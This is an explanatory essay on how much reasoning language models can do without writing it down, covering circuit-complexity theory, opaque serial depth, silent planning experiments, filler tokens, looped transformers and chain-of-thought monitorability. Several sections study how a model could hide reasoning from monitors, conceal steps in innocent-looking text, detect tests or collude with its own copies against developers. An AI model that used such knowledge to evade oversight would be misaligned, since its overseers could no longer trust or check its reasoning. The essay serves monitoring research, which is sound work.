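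Li, Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for transformers whose internal numbers have a fixed precision, as they do in practice. Without written steps, these transformers are even weaker, and can't tell whether a long enough string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. With T written steps, they can compute anything a circuit with T gates can, by writing the output of one gate at each step and looking up earlier outputs as needed. Li, Liu and colleagues' proof allows different parameters for each input length, which makes it somewhat less realistic than Merrill and Sabharwal's, where one set of parameters has to work for every length.

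Li, Liu and colleagues also tested whether written steps help only because they give a model more to learn from. They trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. Some wrote each intermediate result and read it back, while others learned to predict the same results but couldn't read them back. Only the models that could read their results back solved the task well. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed around 20 percent, the same as guessing a number from one to five. So the benefit came from using the results as input, not from the extra information during training.

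More written steps continue to help beyond the cups example. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that raising any reasonable budget of at least n steps to a slightly higher power, for example from n to n^1.01, lets transformers solve some problems they couldn't solve before. This result doesn't depend on an unproved belief like the one about TC⁰ and NC¹, because it builds on a theorem that ordinary computers can solve more problems when they have more time.

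### Why planning may be harder than following cups

Planning, unlike following the cups, requires choosing between actions. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that when actions lead to new situations with certain probabilities, as in the two-step task, finding the best plan is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If a planner could find it in a small number of parallel rounds, all of those problems could be solved that way too, which theorists think is very unlikely.

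When the result of every action is certain, a planner can work very fast in parallel. It can find the best eight-stage route between two places by joining two of the best four-stage routes, which it can build from two-stage routes. It can do this for all pairs of places at once, much as a model can merge swaps.

Chance makes it harder to merge the stages of a plan. Suppose the driver can leave by the bridge, which is sometimes closed, or by the ring road, which is always open. The better route depends on how good her remaining options would be on each side of the river, so she has to evaluate the later part of the trip before choosing the first turn. To prepare the early part separately, a planner would need to store the best choice for every combination of values that the later part might have. That record can become enormous as the planner merges more stages.

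This result concerns perfect plans in the hardest cases, as problems grow without limit. A good plan for three errands may need few steps, and a transformer can examine many short routes in parallel. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that planning is harder still when the planner can't observe the situation directly, as when a doctor sees symptoms but not the disease. In that case, even a polynomial number of written steps would probably not be enough to find the best plan.

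### Opaque serial depth

Researchers at Google DeepMind have developed a way to calculate the limit on silent computation for a particular model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do between steps that people can read. For an ordinary language model, the readable steps are tokens, so the measure covers a single forward pass.

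Brown-Cohen and colleagues break the network's computation into simple operations on one or two numbers, such as multiplying or adding, and count how many have to happen one after another. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers therefore takes two steps, because the network can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums. Counting layers would be simpler, but researchers divide networks into layers in different ways, and some layers do more than others.

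Their small example has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer takes two steps: it multiplies the input by a number, then applies a function that turns negative results into zero. Each unit in the second layer takes four steps, because it does four multiplications at once (one step), adds the results (two steps) and applies the same function (one step). The output takes three steps, one for multiplication and two for addition. The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

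For Gemma 3 27B, a model whose parameters Google has published, the same method gives

11,322 + 20 × log₂(number of tokens in the text).

The model can handle texts of up to 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, so the maximum is 11,322 + 20 × 17 = 11,662 steps. Doubling the text's length adds only 20 steps.

The figure is an upper bound on arithmetic steps, and does not mean that the model can have 11,662 thoughts in a row or silently plan that many moves ahead. Many of the steps go into adding long lists of numbers. Adding 5,000 numbers takes 13 steps, and merging two rearrangements of the cups could take many more. There may also be an undiscovered way to compute the same result in fewer steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gives 14,856 for the same model, because it misses some shortcuts they found by hand.

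The definition also limits the size of the circuit. Without this limit, almost any computation would count as shallow, because a circuit could look up the answer in a table covering every possible input. Similarly, a person with enough memorized responses would never need to plan.

The measure is most useful for comparing designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens, and D is the number of values that represent each token inside the network. C is the number of steps in a latent chain of thought, in which the model feeds its internal activity back to the first layer without turning it into words. The formulas leave out constant factors.

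| Design | How opaque serial depth grows | What happens when the model does more |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) | Twice as much text adds a little |
| Recurrent network, which passes hidden activity from each token to the next | (L + T) × log D | Twice as much text can nearly double it |
| Transformer with a latent chain of thought | L × C × (log T + log D) | Twice as many latent steps roughly double it |
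| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | No limit set by L, T or D | It can increase each time the model reads the memory and writes to it again |

An ordinary transformer can write a million tokens of reasoning without much increase in opaque serial depth, because each token is a readable step. If Gemma 3 27B took 1,000 latent steps instead, the upper bound on its depth would rise to about 11.7 million. Running the same layers several times before each token also increases the depth, in proportion to the number of runs.

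Recurrence doesn't always add this much depth. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, points out that some recurrent designs, such as Mamba, have a mathematically equivalent parallel form. Their depth is only moderately greater than a comparable transformer's, even when they run one token at a time.

All these figures depend on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can use a step to answer questions about the computation, or considering what training encouraged the model to write there. Redwood Research proposes a more definite rule, which counts tokens as readable if the model first learned them from material people can understand and developers haven't added new symbols or trained the model to use the tokens as a code for its internal activity. By this rule, no chain-of-thought model with published parameters has a depth above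 17,000.

Developers can apply Redwood's rule before they train a model, but the rule still counts a chain of thought as readable if ordinary training garbles it. A low score therefore means that only a limited amount of sequential reasoning can bypass the text, but people may still be unable to follow the text.

### Having to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why models write out a chain of thought. A model does so from necessity when it can't do the task otherwise, and from propensity when it doesn't need the written steps but tends to produce them because of its training. For example, a model that takes five lines to add 17 and 25 is probably doing so from propensity.

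We can't distinguish the two by the length of the text. A better test is to remove the written steps and see whether performance falls, much as psychologists block inner speech. In Lee's experiment, correct answers fell from 96 to 3, which shows that the model needed its written steps, at least under the instructions it had.

That necessity is weaker than the kind in the theorems. A model may need to write because no choice of parameters could fit the computation into its layers, or just because it hasn't learned a method that fits without writing. More training could remove the second need without changing the model's design. So evidence that a model needs to write today doesn't show that the next model with the same number of layers will.

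Propensity can change more easily than necessity. Korbak and colleagues warn that penalizing the length of the chain of thought might lead a model to leave out important steps. They also say it is unclear how much of the useful reasoning in chains of thought comes from necessity and how much from propensity. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak argues that researchers have overstated how unreliable written reasoning is by studying tasks that don't require it, where the text may be only for show.

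The limit on layers can explain why hard reasoning is serial and external, but neither it nor the theorems explain why models reason in ordinary language. A model needs to put its results into tokens, but the proofs work equally well if those tokens are 0s and 1s. The most likely reason models use words is that they first learn from human writing, and so tend to use words with their usual meanings.

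Korbak and colleagues combine two claims in what they call the externalized reasoning property. For sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes. The first claim has mathematical support, while the second is based on observing current models and could stop being true with further training. Even if both are true, a model could write down only the harmless part of its reasoning, as long as the rest is short enough to fit within its layers.

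## How much can a language model plan without writing it down?

A language model can choose the last word of a line of verse before it starts writing the line. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it finish the couplet. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began. Because the model produces one token at a time, they had expected it to write a sensible line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

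To find this activity, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million "features", units that often respond to something recognizable, such as a word or a rhyme. Tracing how features affect one another suggests how the model reached its output, but the imitation is imperfect, so they tested the idea by changing activity in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", words in the middle of the line changed to lead up to "habit". Suppressing both words and adding "green" affected the last word only when done at the line break.

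They then added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70 percent of the time. After "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", the model originally wrote a line ending in "might". With "green" added, it wrote about shelves of stories, "vibrant and green". "Green" doesn't rhyme with "delight", so the added word overrode the rhyme.

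This was a short plan. The model chose one word, seven words ahead, and seems to have chosen the rest of the line as it wrote, influenced by the planned ending. It didn't need to write the planned word down first, because later columns could access it. The experiment doesn't show the model comparing several complete lines and picking the best.

Models may not always plan their rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model was improvising in the others or because their features didn't include the right words. They also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successes.

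Later work suggests that this sort of planning is common. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method called steering, which adds a chosen list of numbers to a model's internal activity. Across many models, they could change the rhyme at the end of a line or the model's answer to a question.

Models can also take dependent steps in a single pass, without writing them down. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" when given a two-step question, the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues found intermediate activity for Texas inside the model, along with a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

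### Three minutes of human work

Researchers measure how much reasoning models can do silently by asking them questions and not letting them write anything before they answer. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models this way, from OpenAI's GPT-2 (released in 2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). They used 43 sets of questions on mathematics, coding, general knowledge, software tool use, and safety topics such as scheming.

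They measured the difficulty of each question by how long a person with a calculator, paper and pencil takes to answer it. They had records of people's times for some questions and ran small trials for others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the time after seeing examples of real human times. They then fitted a curve to each model's results to find what they call its time horizon, the human answering time at which the model gets half the questions right.

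GPT-5.5 has a silent time horizon of about three minutes. Success falls gradually as questions get longer, rather than dropping off sharply at three minutes. If the odds of success halved each time question length doubled, a model with a three-minute horizon would correctly answer 67 percent of 90-second questions, 50 percent of three-minute questions, 33 percent of six-minute questions and 20 percent of 12-minute questions.

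Ward and colleagues also measured a question's difficulty by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, used in a correct attempt, out of eight attempts. GPT-5.5 can answer questions for which o3-mini needs about 1,500 tokens without writing out any reasoning. It may not be doing all of that reasoning in one pass, because some of o3-mini's text may have been unnecessary, and GPT-5.5 may recall facts that o3-mini had to work out.

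The silent horizon has doubled about every 373 days since 2019, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. The trend changes little when Ward and colleagues use only questions with measured human times or drop any one model. If the trend continues, the horizon will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, or almost 10 minutes by 2030 at the slow end of the interval.

Models have improved faster when they can write out their reasoning. In an earlier study, Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon for software tasks doubled every 182 days when models could use a chain of thought. At that rate, the horizon grows 16-fold in two years, while the horizon without written reasoning grows about fourfold. The two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most of the gains since then came from written reasoning. So models can do more silently each year, but the hardest tasks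 they can do may depend on writing as much as ever. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test memory more than reasoning. They also expect their figures to be too low in some respects. Reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately, so they may do badly just because the format is unfamiliar. A model could also hide reasoning in innocent-looking text, which these tests would miss. The researchers are measuring how much reasoning models could hide, and they don't claim that models do hide it.

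Measuring difficulty in human minutes is also a problem for planning because different tasks are hard for people and models. The model in Lee's first experiment almost always failed to follow two rearrangements silently, although a person with a pencil could do it in well under a minute. GPT-5.5 may do better than that model, but an average over 43 sets of questions doesn't show how many dependent steps any model can take. Some of the questions also let a model act over several turns, so even a model that can't write down its reasoning can try something and read the result, much as a Tetris player turns a shape to see how it fits.

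Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction, whether a situation looks like a test, or which of several visible options to take. They think it is probably too short for complicated long-term plans, such as cooperating with other copies of the model against its developers.

### What meaningless text adds

In the experiment by Jason Wei and colleagues, a row of dots before the answer didn't help. Some newer models do benefit from meaningless text. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave models 907 fairly easy competition math problems and made them answer immediately (*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*). Claude Opus 4.5 got 45 percent right. It got 51 percent right when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem. A passage of placeholder Latin worked equally well, and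 so did stating the problem five times.

Meaningless text probably helps because each extra token gives the model another column to compute in. To work out (77 + 56) × (35 − 12), one column could do the addition while another does the subtraction, and a later column could multiply the results. Extra columns let a model do more things at once, but they don't add layers, so they can't help much when every step depends on the one before. This explanation fits the theory that the number of layers limits silent reasoning, and it also fits the size of the effect. Opus 4.5 solved 91 percent of the problems when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, so meaningless text closed about an eighth of the gap between answering at once and writing out the work.

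The table shows Greenblatt's results for computer-generated arithmetic problems.

| Model | Answering at once | After counting to 100 | After seeing the problem ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |

All four models had extra columns available, but GPT-4.1 didn't benefit from them, and counting made Gemini 3 Pro perform much worse. A model must have learned to use the extra columns. The earliest model Greenblatt found to benefit was Claude 3 Opus, so the ability had existed for some time before anyone noticed it. Greenblatt cautions that the benefit may be limited to arithmetic, which many of the competition problems also involve.

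These experiments also provide a rough check on the three-minute figure. With each problem repeated five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half of those that would take a strong high-school competitor three to four minutes. Opus 4.5 estimated these times itself, so the agreement is encouraging but weak evidence. The results also show that silent reasoning is uneven. Opus 4.5 correctly worked out that police could handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs in 105 ways (7 × 5 × 3), but it failed to count the eight three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11.

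### Better prediction rewards silent steps

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. It can't write out intermediate steps before each prediction. If the author left those steps out of the text, the model has to compute them in its layers or guess.

Programmers write tests such as "assert (4 + 5) * 3 == 27". A model can predict the 27 only if it remembers the answer or works it out before writing anything. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes this line and found that "4 + 5" activated features that would by default make the model write "9". Other features represented the upcoming multiplication, and the model used the 9 as an intermediate result. Training that improves prediction on such text directly rewards this kind of unwritten reasoning.

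OpenAI measures this progress by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the logarithm of its models' perplexity on its own computer code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began solving open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 gave the token that actually came next a geometric average probability of about 40 percent, and the recent model gave it about 47 percent.

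A drop of 0.15 seems to matter a great deal for silent reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low, Che and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied what makes a chain of thought more or less useful to an observer, using models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. They used two indirect measures. The first was how well a model does without a chain of thought, since an observer learns nothing from reasoning that the model doesn't need to write. The second was controllability, meaning how well a model can change what its chain of thought shows when told to.

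Wang and colleagues examined four influences on these measures: pretraining, network design, reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behavior) and training on text written by other models. Models with lower perplexity were better at silent reasoning, and some changes to the design also improved it. Reinforcement learning and model-written text could increase controllability. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers make them more intelligent.

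*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, supports the first finding with evidence that a model's perplexity after pretraining is strongly correlated with how well the finished model reasons silently. A correlation across generations of models can't prove that better prediction causes better silent reasoning, because newer models often differ in size and design too. But pretraining directly rewards silent reasoning steps, so better prediction probably contributes.

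In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, and that they got worse with more post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra could follow instructions to change its reasoning in 60.9 percent of cases, up from 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. So the effect of post-training probably depends on what it rewards and what text it uses.

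Neither measure shows that a model is concealing anything. According to a report by Inc. Russia, Wang and colleagues found that in some tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at getting past a monitor. A model that is good at silent reasoning may still write out its steps.

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's models barely improved on perplexity in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved a lot from GPT-5.3 through GPT-6.2. The slow period agrees with Ward and colleagues' finding that most progress after GPT-4 came from written reasoning. But much of the recent improvement came after GPT-5.5, the newest model they tested. The three-minute figure is therefore probably too low for the best current models, and silent reasoning may have started to improve faster than doubling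 once a year. However, Mowshowitz notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden improvement may partly reflect how OpenAI measured it.

### Running the same layers again

A model can also reason more between tokens if it has more layers, or if it uses the same layers more than once. GPT-6 Astra reportedly does the latter. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains this with a model that has four layers. If it goes through the second and third layers three times before moving on to the fourth, each token gets eight layers of processing:

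1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4.

A model like this is called a looped transformer, and the repetition gives it recurrent depth. Unlike an ordinary transformer, it can send results from the third layer back to the second without writing anything.

Many people found this alarming because they associated it with models that reason indefinitely in lists of numbers nobody can read. Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He was arguing that the total number of layers between tokens matters more than whether some of them are repeats. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers. If GPT-4 had 120, Astra could have the equivalent of up to 240, and would raise no concerns that an ordinary 240-layer model doesn't. Few people objected when OpenAI doubled the number of layers from 48 in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3.

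This is a sound reply to the claim that looping is dangerous in itself. It is also consistent with the measure of opaque serial depth, which counts repeated layers like any others. If each step of a plan needs the result of the one before, doubling the depth at most doubles the number of steps a model can take between two tokens. The model would still have to use its chain of thought for a plan that needs thousands of such steps.

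But depth only sets an upper limit on silent reasoning, and how close a model gets to that limit depends on its training. Astra may therefore be able to do more than twice as much silent reasoning as GPT-4, even with at most twice the depth. Pachocki's figure also describes only one model, and a developer who has learned to train a model with a few loops may find it easier to add more later.

One reason not to add many more loops is that they leave less computation for writing tokens. With 240,000 layers of processing per answer, a model that uses 120 layers per token can write 2,000 tokens, while one that uses 240 can write only 1,000. The extra processing may make each token better, and Astral Codex Ten infers that OpenAI found the best balance at a few loops. Looping also adds less ability than building new layers, because a new layer has its own parameters and can store new knowledge,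 while a repeated layer only reuses what it already has.

Looping also attracted attention because people suspected that Astra's reasoning was hidden. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, reasonably questions whether looping and hidden reasoning are related. Looping affects how much a model can do without writing, but how much it actually writes also depends on training. Developers could train a looped model to write out every step, or train an ordinary model to write less by penalizing long answers. To isolate the effect of looping, researchers would need to train two models in the same way, one with loops and one without, and compare their chains of thought.

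Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (2026) reports that three safety researchers at OpenAI, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had also raised concerns that the company might be giving its models a new ability to hide their thinking. OpenAI dismissed all three around the start of October 2026. It says they mishandled sensitive information and denies that it dismissed them for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute its account.

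### Each written token has a cost

Users pay for written reasoning and have to wait for it, so developers have reasons to shorten it. But a forward pass through an ordinary transformer takes the same amount of computation however well the model uses its layers, so any silent reasoning step that fits into a pass the model already has to make adds no computation.

A common way to shorten reasoning is to include length in the reward during training. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published a simple version in January 2025, for its model Kimi k1.5. The model answers the same question several times, and each correct answer receives an extra reward of

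0.5 − (its length − the shortest length) ÷ (the longest length − the shortest length).

If three correct answers take 400, 1,000 and 1,600 tokens, they receive 0.5, 0 and −0.5 points. A wrong answer can lose points for being long but can't gain any for being short.

An invented example shows how this pressure combines with better pretraining. Suppose a model earns one point for a correct answer and receives a penalty for every 100 tokens of reasoning.

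| Written reasoning | Correct answers | Average score, penalty of 0.01 | Average score, penalty of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens | 96% | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 300 tokens | 90% | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| None | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The low penalty favors writing 600 tokens, and the high one favors writing 300. If better pretraining raises the model's silent accuracy from 60 to 85 percent, the model still does best by writing 600 tokens under the low penalty, but it now does best by writing nothing under the high one. Better silent reasoning therefore makes it possible to stop writing, but stopping may be worthwhile only if the length penalty is high enough.

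Training a model to write a shorter chain of thought may at first remove only padding, so an observer doesn't always lose useful information. After that, the model may start doing useful steps without writing them down, or skip them and make more mistakes. If the training has made the model more accurate when it answers without writing any reasoning, it probably now does some of that reasoning internally.

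Developers can also keep reasoning in writing by using a smaller model with a longer chain of thought. According to Inc. Russia, earlier research at OpenAI found that a relatively small model with a long chain can sometimes match a more powerful one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, which could be expensive for a company that answers millions of questions.

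### Removing the steps one at a time

Researchers can also train a model to do without written steps. In 2024, Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber began with models that had learned to write out their working, then removed a little of it at each stage of training until only the question and answer remained. GPT-2 Small, a model with only 12 layers, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers this way with up to 99 percent accuracy. The same model, trained from the start to answer directly, couldn't get beyond four-digit numbers.

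There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers, so the model can't have been recalling answers the way people did after long practice at adding numbers to letters. It had learned to do the calculation in its layers. Those layers were sufficient from the start, and the model needed written steps only to learn how to use them.

The method worked less well on problems that vary more. A larger model, Mistral 7B, solved just over half of a set of grade-school word problems without writing out any steps. Multiplication always follows the same procedure, so a model can learn one way to fit it into its layers, but each word problem may need a different sequence of steps. Planning a new route is more like solving a word problem in this respect.

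Later in 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues adapted the idea in a method called Coconut, which gradually replaces the written steps in a chain of thought with latent ones. Because a latent step is a list of numbers rather than a word, the model can keep several possible next steps open at once, whereas writing a step out usually commits the model to one.

This helped with a task that resembles planning, in which the model had to find a path through a network of made-up facts to the right conclusion. Coconut was right 97 percent of the time, compared with about 78 percent for written reasoning. But a model trained by Deng and colleagues' method scored 98 percent with no latent steps at all, so the improvement may have come from gradually removing the written steps rather than from the latent chain. Coconut did worse than written reasoning on grade-school word problems, scoring 34 percent compared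 with 43 percent. These were small models based on GPT-2, and the results don't show how well the method would work in a large one.

Latent reasoning is also hard to learn. A model can learn to reason in words by imitating the many examples in human writing, but that writing has no examples of useful lists of numbers to pass from the last layer to the first. Astral Codex Ten gives this as the reason developers can't yet let a model loop until it has solved a problem. This is a practical obstacle that better training methods could overcome.

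Training can also lead a model to put more of its reasoning back into the text. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a method that rewards a model when reading its chain of thought makes its output easier to predict. They tried it on three models whose chains of thought researchers had deliberately made less useful to a monitor, in one case by compressing the text, and monitorability improved in all three. Such training encourages a model to write its steps down, but it doesn't remove the ability to carry them out without writing them.

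## How far does the parallel between people and language models hold?

Reasoning models tend to write a longer chain of thought for problems that take people longer. Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues reported this in November 2025 in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. They used seven kinds of problem: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judging whether statements are consistent, working out relations (if A is above B and B is above C, is A above C?), everyday judgments about causes, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out a transformation from pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid.

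De Varda and colleagues timed people's answers but counted the tokens in the models' chains of thought, because a model's speed depends more on its hardware than on the problem (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*). *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports the correlations between people's times and the chain lengths of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average correlation within each kind of problem was 0.57, so chain length accounted for about a third of the variation in people's times (0.57² ≈ 0.32). The correlation between kinds of problem was 0.97.

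The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only seven points, with arithmetic at the low end and ARC at the high end. Almost any measure of work would rank adding two numbers below an ARC puzzle. The 0.57 is better evidence because it compares problems of the same kind.

Both figures measure how much work a problem takes, not whether people did it in words or on paper. De Varda doubts that the models themselves reason in language, because their text often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right. Most of the seven tasks also involve no planning. ARC comes closest, since people build their answer by editing a grid, but the match between people and models on individual ARC problems is weak. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, puts it between 0.16 and 0.30 for five reasoning models.

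### Does the extra text do extra work?

If a model writes more on hard problems because it needs more steps, it should do worse when it is given fewer. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (*Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, 2026) tested this on six of the seven tasks with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose parameters anyone can download. They varied the length of its reasoning and in one condition removed it. Accuracy barely changed in five of the six tasks. The model also wrote about as much when adding two-digit numbers as when adding single digits, although people took longer on the two-digit sums.

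On most of these tasks, then, the model probably writes out of habit rather than need, so the correlation compares people's thinking time with that habit. Some of people's thinking time may also be unnecessary, which makes the difference between people and models less clear. In Lawson, Larrick and Soll's study, restricting deliberation lowered people's accuracy only modestly.

Hu and Wang's study answers part of the objection. They compared harder and easier sums, for example with and without a carry, in two sizes of gpt-oss at three effort settings. The models used more tokens on the harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons. People were reliably slower when a sum in digits needed a carry, but not when the sum was in words. The larger model's reasoning lengths showed the same pattern, which a fixed habit of writing long answers wouldn't produce.

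Hu and Wang's main result is weaker. The match with human times stayed almost the same at low, medium and high effort, with correlations between kinds of problem of 0.893, 0.887 and 0.892. But the effort setting hardly changed how much the models wrote, and it made almost no difference on arithmetic. Hu and Wang warn that a stable match means little if the setting doesn't change the length. Their statistical test was also inconclusive, favoring "no difference" by only about 2.4 to 1. The study doesn't show whether the match would hold if a model did much more or much less reasoning.

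### When to give up

The same problems can be hard for both people and models, even if the two differ in when they stop working on them. Wang reanalyzed de Varda and colleagues' data to compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On ARC, people who solved a puzzle spent about 27 percent longer on it than people who failed it. Models' failed chains of thought, by contrast, were about 26 percent longer than their successful ones.

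It matters that these are attempts at the same puzzle. Suppose 100 people try an easy puzzle and 100 try a hard one.

| | Solved it | Average time if solved | Average time if failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzle | 80 | 2 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Hard puzzle | 40 | 3 minutes | 2.4 minutes |

Successes take 25 percent longer than failures on each puzzle. Across both puzzles, however, successes average 2.3 minutes and failures 2.2, because most failures come from the hard puzzle, where everyone takes longer. The human data show this pattern, with an overall difference close to zero and a clear one only when one compares attempts at the same puzzle.

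Some people seem to have given up early, while others worked hard and still failed. In the quickest quarter of failed attempts, people made a median of 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. Stopping early is sensible if more work seems unlikely to help and the person has other things to do. A model trained only on whether its answers are right gets the same reward for a long failure as for a short one. The failed ARC chains also contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm", even when Wang compared chains of similar length.

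The contrast is weaker elsewhere. The estimates for everyday judgments point the same way, but the one for people could be due to chance. On relational problems, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analyzed them separately, and each model made only five to eight errors. The data also contain only one attempt per model on each problem, so they can compare different models on the same puzzle but can't show how one model's successes and failures on that puzzle differ. The models also did poorly on ARC. QwQ-32B failed 380 of 400 puzzles, and a model that solves most of them might stop differently.

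### When thinking in words makes things worse

If people and models reason alike, they might also do worse on the same tasks when they reason. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models with and without a chain of thought on six tasks where psychologists had found that people do worse when they deliberate or explain in words.

| Task | Effect of written reasoning on models |
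|---|---|
| Judging whether a string of letters fits a hidden pattern | Most did worse; GPT-4o fell from 87.5% to 64.4% |
| Picking out a face seen earlier from similar ones | All six scored lower; GPT-4o fell from 64% to 51.2% |
| Learning labels for ten vehicles when a rule has exceptions | All three learned more slowly; GPT-4o took 12.5 passes through the list instead of 2.9 |
| Spotting that two statements contradict each other | Mixed; GPT-4o rose from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set |
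| Judging how full a cup must be for its water to reach the rim at a given tilt | No reliable change |
| Choosing the best of four apartments | Mostly better; Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 81% to 95% when the best one stood out |

The vehicle task shows how written reasoning can reduce accuracy. One feature predicted the right label for eight of the ten vehicles, while the license plate identified each vehicle. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, it kept looking for a general rule and stayed at about eight out of ten. With a firm instruction to match license plates, it did as well with reasoning as without. Written reasoning therefore led it to choose a worse method, although it could still use the better one. Williams and colleagues found in 2013 that people asked to explain such labels also tended to look for a general rule.

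Liu and colleagues attribute the shared failures to language, which is poor at describing faces or irregular patterns. Where people's difficulty has another source, models needn't share it. In the original apartment study, people saw 48 statements for four seconds each and had to remember them. The models had 320 statements, all still in the prompt when they chose. (The human result is also doubtful. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues ran a large replication in 2015 and found no advantage for people who were distracted instead of deliberating.)

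These models date from 2024, but written reasoning can also make newer ones perform worse. *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B did worse on a palindrome test when it reasoned first, while reasoning made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on several similar tasks. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped models with questions about what a speaker intends, but sometimes led them to abandon a correct first answer about everyday physics. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), longer reasoning was associated with failure on questions about other people's beliefs. Harder questions could explain both the longer reasoning and the failures, but limiting the reasoning also improved results, so the reasoning itself probably did some of the harm.

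None of these directly retests the parallel with people. A person checking a palindrome does better by going letter by letter, so a model that does worse that way is failing differently from a person.

### How much of the likeness comes from human text?

People usually write longer worked solutions for harder problems, and Vankov and colleagues suggest that models reproduce this pattern because their training data contains it. If so, comparing models with people partly means comparing people with text that people wrote.

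*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test of the parallel. DeepSeek-R1 developed its long chains of thought through reinforcement learning. Its developers then trained six smaller models to imitate the text it wrote. Hu and colleagues measured how well each model's output length matched human response times.

| Model | Average correlation with human times |
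|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3, a standard model | 0.56 |
| Six ordinary models, told to think step by step | 0.53 |
| Six models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 0.34 |

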